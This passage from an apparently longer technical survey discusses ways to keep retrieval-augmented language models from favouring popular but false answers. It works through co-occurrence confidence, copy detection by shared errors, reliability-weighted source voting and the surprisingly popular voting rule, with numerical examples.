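Recalibration makes confidence scores match accuracy more closely but hardly changes how answers rank. Adding popularity does improve the ranking. Ni and colleagues trained the same network with and without the co-occurrence count, and including it raised the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one from 84.0% to 87.7%. The benefit was greatest for films, where adding all three measures raised the share of correctly sorted answers from 81.9% to 91.4%. For birthplaces, the share rose only from 68.7% to 71.8%.

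This method is meant to reduce confidence in popular errors, but it uses frequency as evidence of truth. On films, the median right answer from the three Qwen2.5 models appeared with its film in 15 to 24 Wikipedia articles, while the median wrong answer appeared with it in none. The network can therefore learn to assign higher confidence to answers that often appear near the subject. This usually raises confidence in true, popular answers but is likely to lower it for true answers that few articles mention. Ni and colleagues set missing counts to zero, so a correct fact absent from Wikipedia would look like an invented one. Confidence could also rise for a myth that often appears near its subject, just as such a myth could pass QuCo-RAG's phrase check.

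Training the network also requires labelled answers, preferably on the same subject. When Ni and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on another, adding co-occurrence improved the ranking only from 82.8% to 84.5% and made calibration slightly worse. The model can estimate popularity itself, which removes the need for a corpus, but this method sorted only 79.0% of answers correctly.

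### Finding copies by their shared mistakes

The methods so far adjust a model's output. If 400 pages repeat one original, a more direct remedy is to stop counting them as 400 independent sources. Copy detection, which improved the bookstore vote in Dong and colleagues' 2009 study, does this by looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate sources will often agree because both are right, but a shared unusual error is hard to explain unless one copied the other or both used the same source.

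Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten false values. Two independent sources then give the same false value 0.4% of the time (0.2² / 10). If one copies the other 80% of the time, this rises to about 16%, or 40 times as high. The probability that both give the true value rises only from 64% to 77%. Shared errors are therefore strong evidence of copying, unlike shared true values, which are almost no evidence.

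The program needs many claims from each source, since one shared error might be a coincidence. It also has to classify values as errors before the correct values are known. Dong and colleagues' method starts with provisional answers, uses them to estimate accuracy and copying, and then revises the answers. If the first answers include a widespread falsehood, the accurate sources that contradict it appear to share an error, and the program may discount them as copiers.

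Popular misconceptions also violate the assumption that errors scatter. If half of all errors fall on one wrong answer, two independent sources share an error at nearly three times the calculated rate. The program may then label them copiers and discount the misconception for the wrong reason, along with some of their accurate claims.

Copy detection seldom harms a true, popular answer, because such an answer usually has several independent sources, which remain after copies are discounted. But when writers checked a story before repeating it, copy detection discards real confirmation.

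### Weighting sources by their reliability

A program can also give more weight to accurate sources. If sources err independently, a standard weighted vote between two answers gives a source that is right with probability p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so outvoting the stronger source takes six of the weaker ones.

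In 2015, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google proposed Knowledge-Based Trust, which estimates a website's accuracy from the correctness of the facts that software extracts from it. The score doesn't depend on links, so an obscure site can outrank a famous one. But the software must be able to extract and check enough facts from a site to rate it, which puts small sites about unusual subjects at a disadvantage.

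*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies the idea to language models. Its system, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability by checking it against the others, without human fact-checkers. It then retrieves relevant documents from reliable sources and combines their answers in a weighted vote. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability to guide the model's chain of reasoning.

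Weighting sources by how often they agree with one another can reintroduce popularity bias. Suppose three websites copy an original that is right 60% of the time, while two independent websites are each right 90% of the time. The three copies always form a majority of the five. A program that scored each site by its agreement with the majority would give the copies 100%. Each independent site would get little more than 54%, because it agrees with the copies mainly when both are right (0.9 × 0.6). The weighted vote would then give the least accurate sites the most weight. Removing the copies first would help, but independent sites that share a misconception can also raise one another's scores.

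Reputation is an alternative to cross-checking, but the RA-RAG paper warns that some sources have no clear reputation and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Reputation may also reflect popularity. For example, the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments favoured newspapers with larger circulations.

Reliability weights can overturn a true, popular answer if a trusted source is wrong. An encyclopedia with a weight of 2.2 would outvote five weaker pages that correctly disagree with it. A single reliability score can also be misleading if a source is accurate on some subjects but not others. A program may therefore need separate scores by subject, though it would have less evidence for each.

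Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* that six widely used models favour what the user supplies over what the system retrieves, even when the user is wrong. They call this kind of deference "authority bias". A RAG system could therefore weight its sources perfectly and still repeat a myth because the user mentioned it. Their remedy is to find the conflicting statements and assess the credibility of the passages that contain them before the model answers.

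### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a voting rule in 2017 in which each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. According to *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), the rule for questions with two possible answers is to choose the one whose actual share of the votes is higher than its average predicted share.

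Suppose that 100 people consider whether John Glenn was the first American in space:

| Group | People | Average prediction for "yes" | Average prediction for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 65 | 85% | 15% |
| Answer "no" | 35 | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100 | 80% | 20% |

"Yes" won the majority vote with 65%, but people expected it to get 80%. "No" got 35%, more than the 20% people expected, so the rule correctly selects "no". The rule works here because people who know about Shepard also know that many others will say Glenn, while people who believe the myth see little reason for anyone to disagree.

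Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) report in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that the surprisingly popular rule provably finds the truth even when experts are a minority. The rule is practical for choosing from a short list, but applying it directly to a full ranking would require too much information from each voter. Their versions require only part of each voter's ranking and predictions, and even a little information about predictions helped these versions outperform ordinary voting methods.

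The rule doesn't penalise an answer merely for being popular. If 80% of people give a true answer and people predicted on average that 75% would, the rule selects that answer. The rule can fail when a truth is so obvious that everyone expects near-total agreement. Suppose 97% of people say Paris is the capital of France, 3% press the wrong button, and the average prediction for Paris is 99%. The wrong answer then has 3% of the votes against an expected 1%, so the rule selects it.

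The results for language models are less encouraging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the surprisingly popular rule to a group of models, basing the predictions on how likely one model is to give an answer, given another model's answer. It proves that, under its assumptions, the rule does worse on average than a majority vote. An inverse version, which uses the predictions that would follow if the models had given different answers, does better than both. But an average over all questions can hide how the rule performs on the few where most models share a mistake, which are the ones Prelec and colleagues designed it for.

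The standard rule also assumes a large panel, which a small group of models is not. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models from different companies marked student work and predicted one another's marks. Because the panel was small, the study averaged the three sets of predictions and chose the mark with the highest total, and it treats the results as exploratory. This variant omits the comparison between votes and predictions that makes the standard rule work. It selects the mark that the models most expect, which is closer to a popularity vote than to a correction for popularity.
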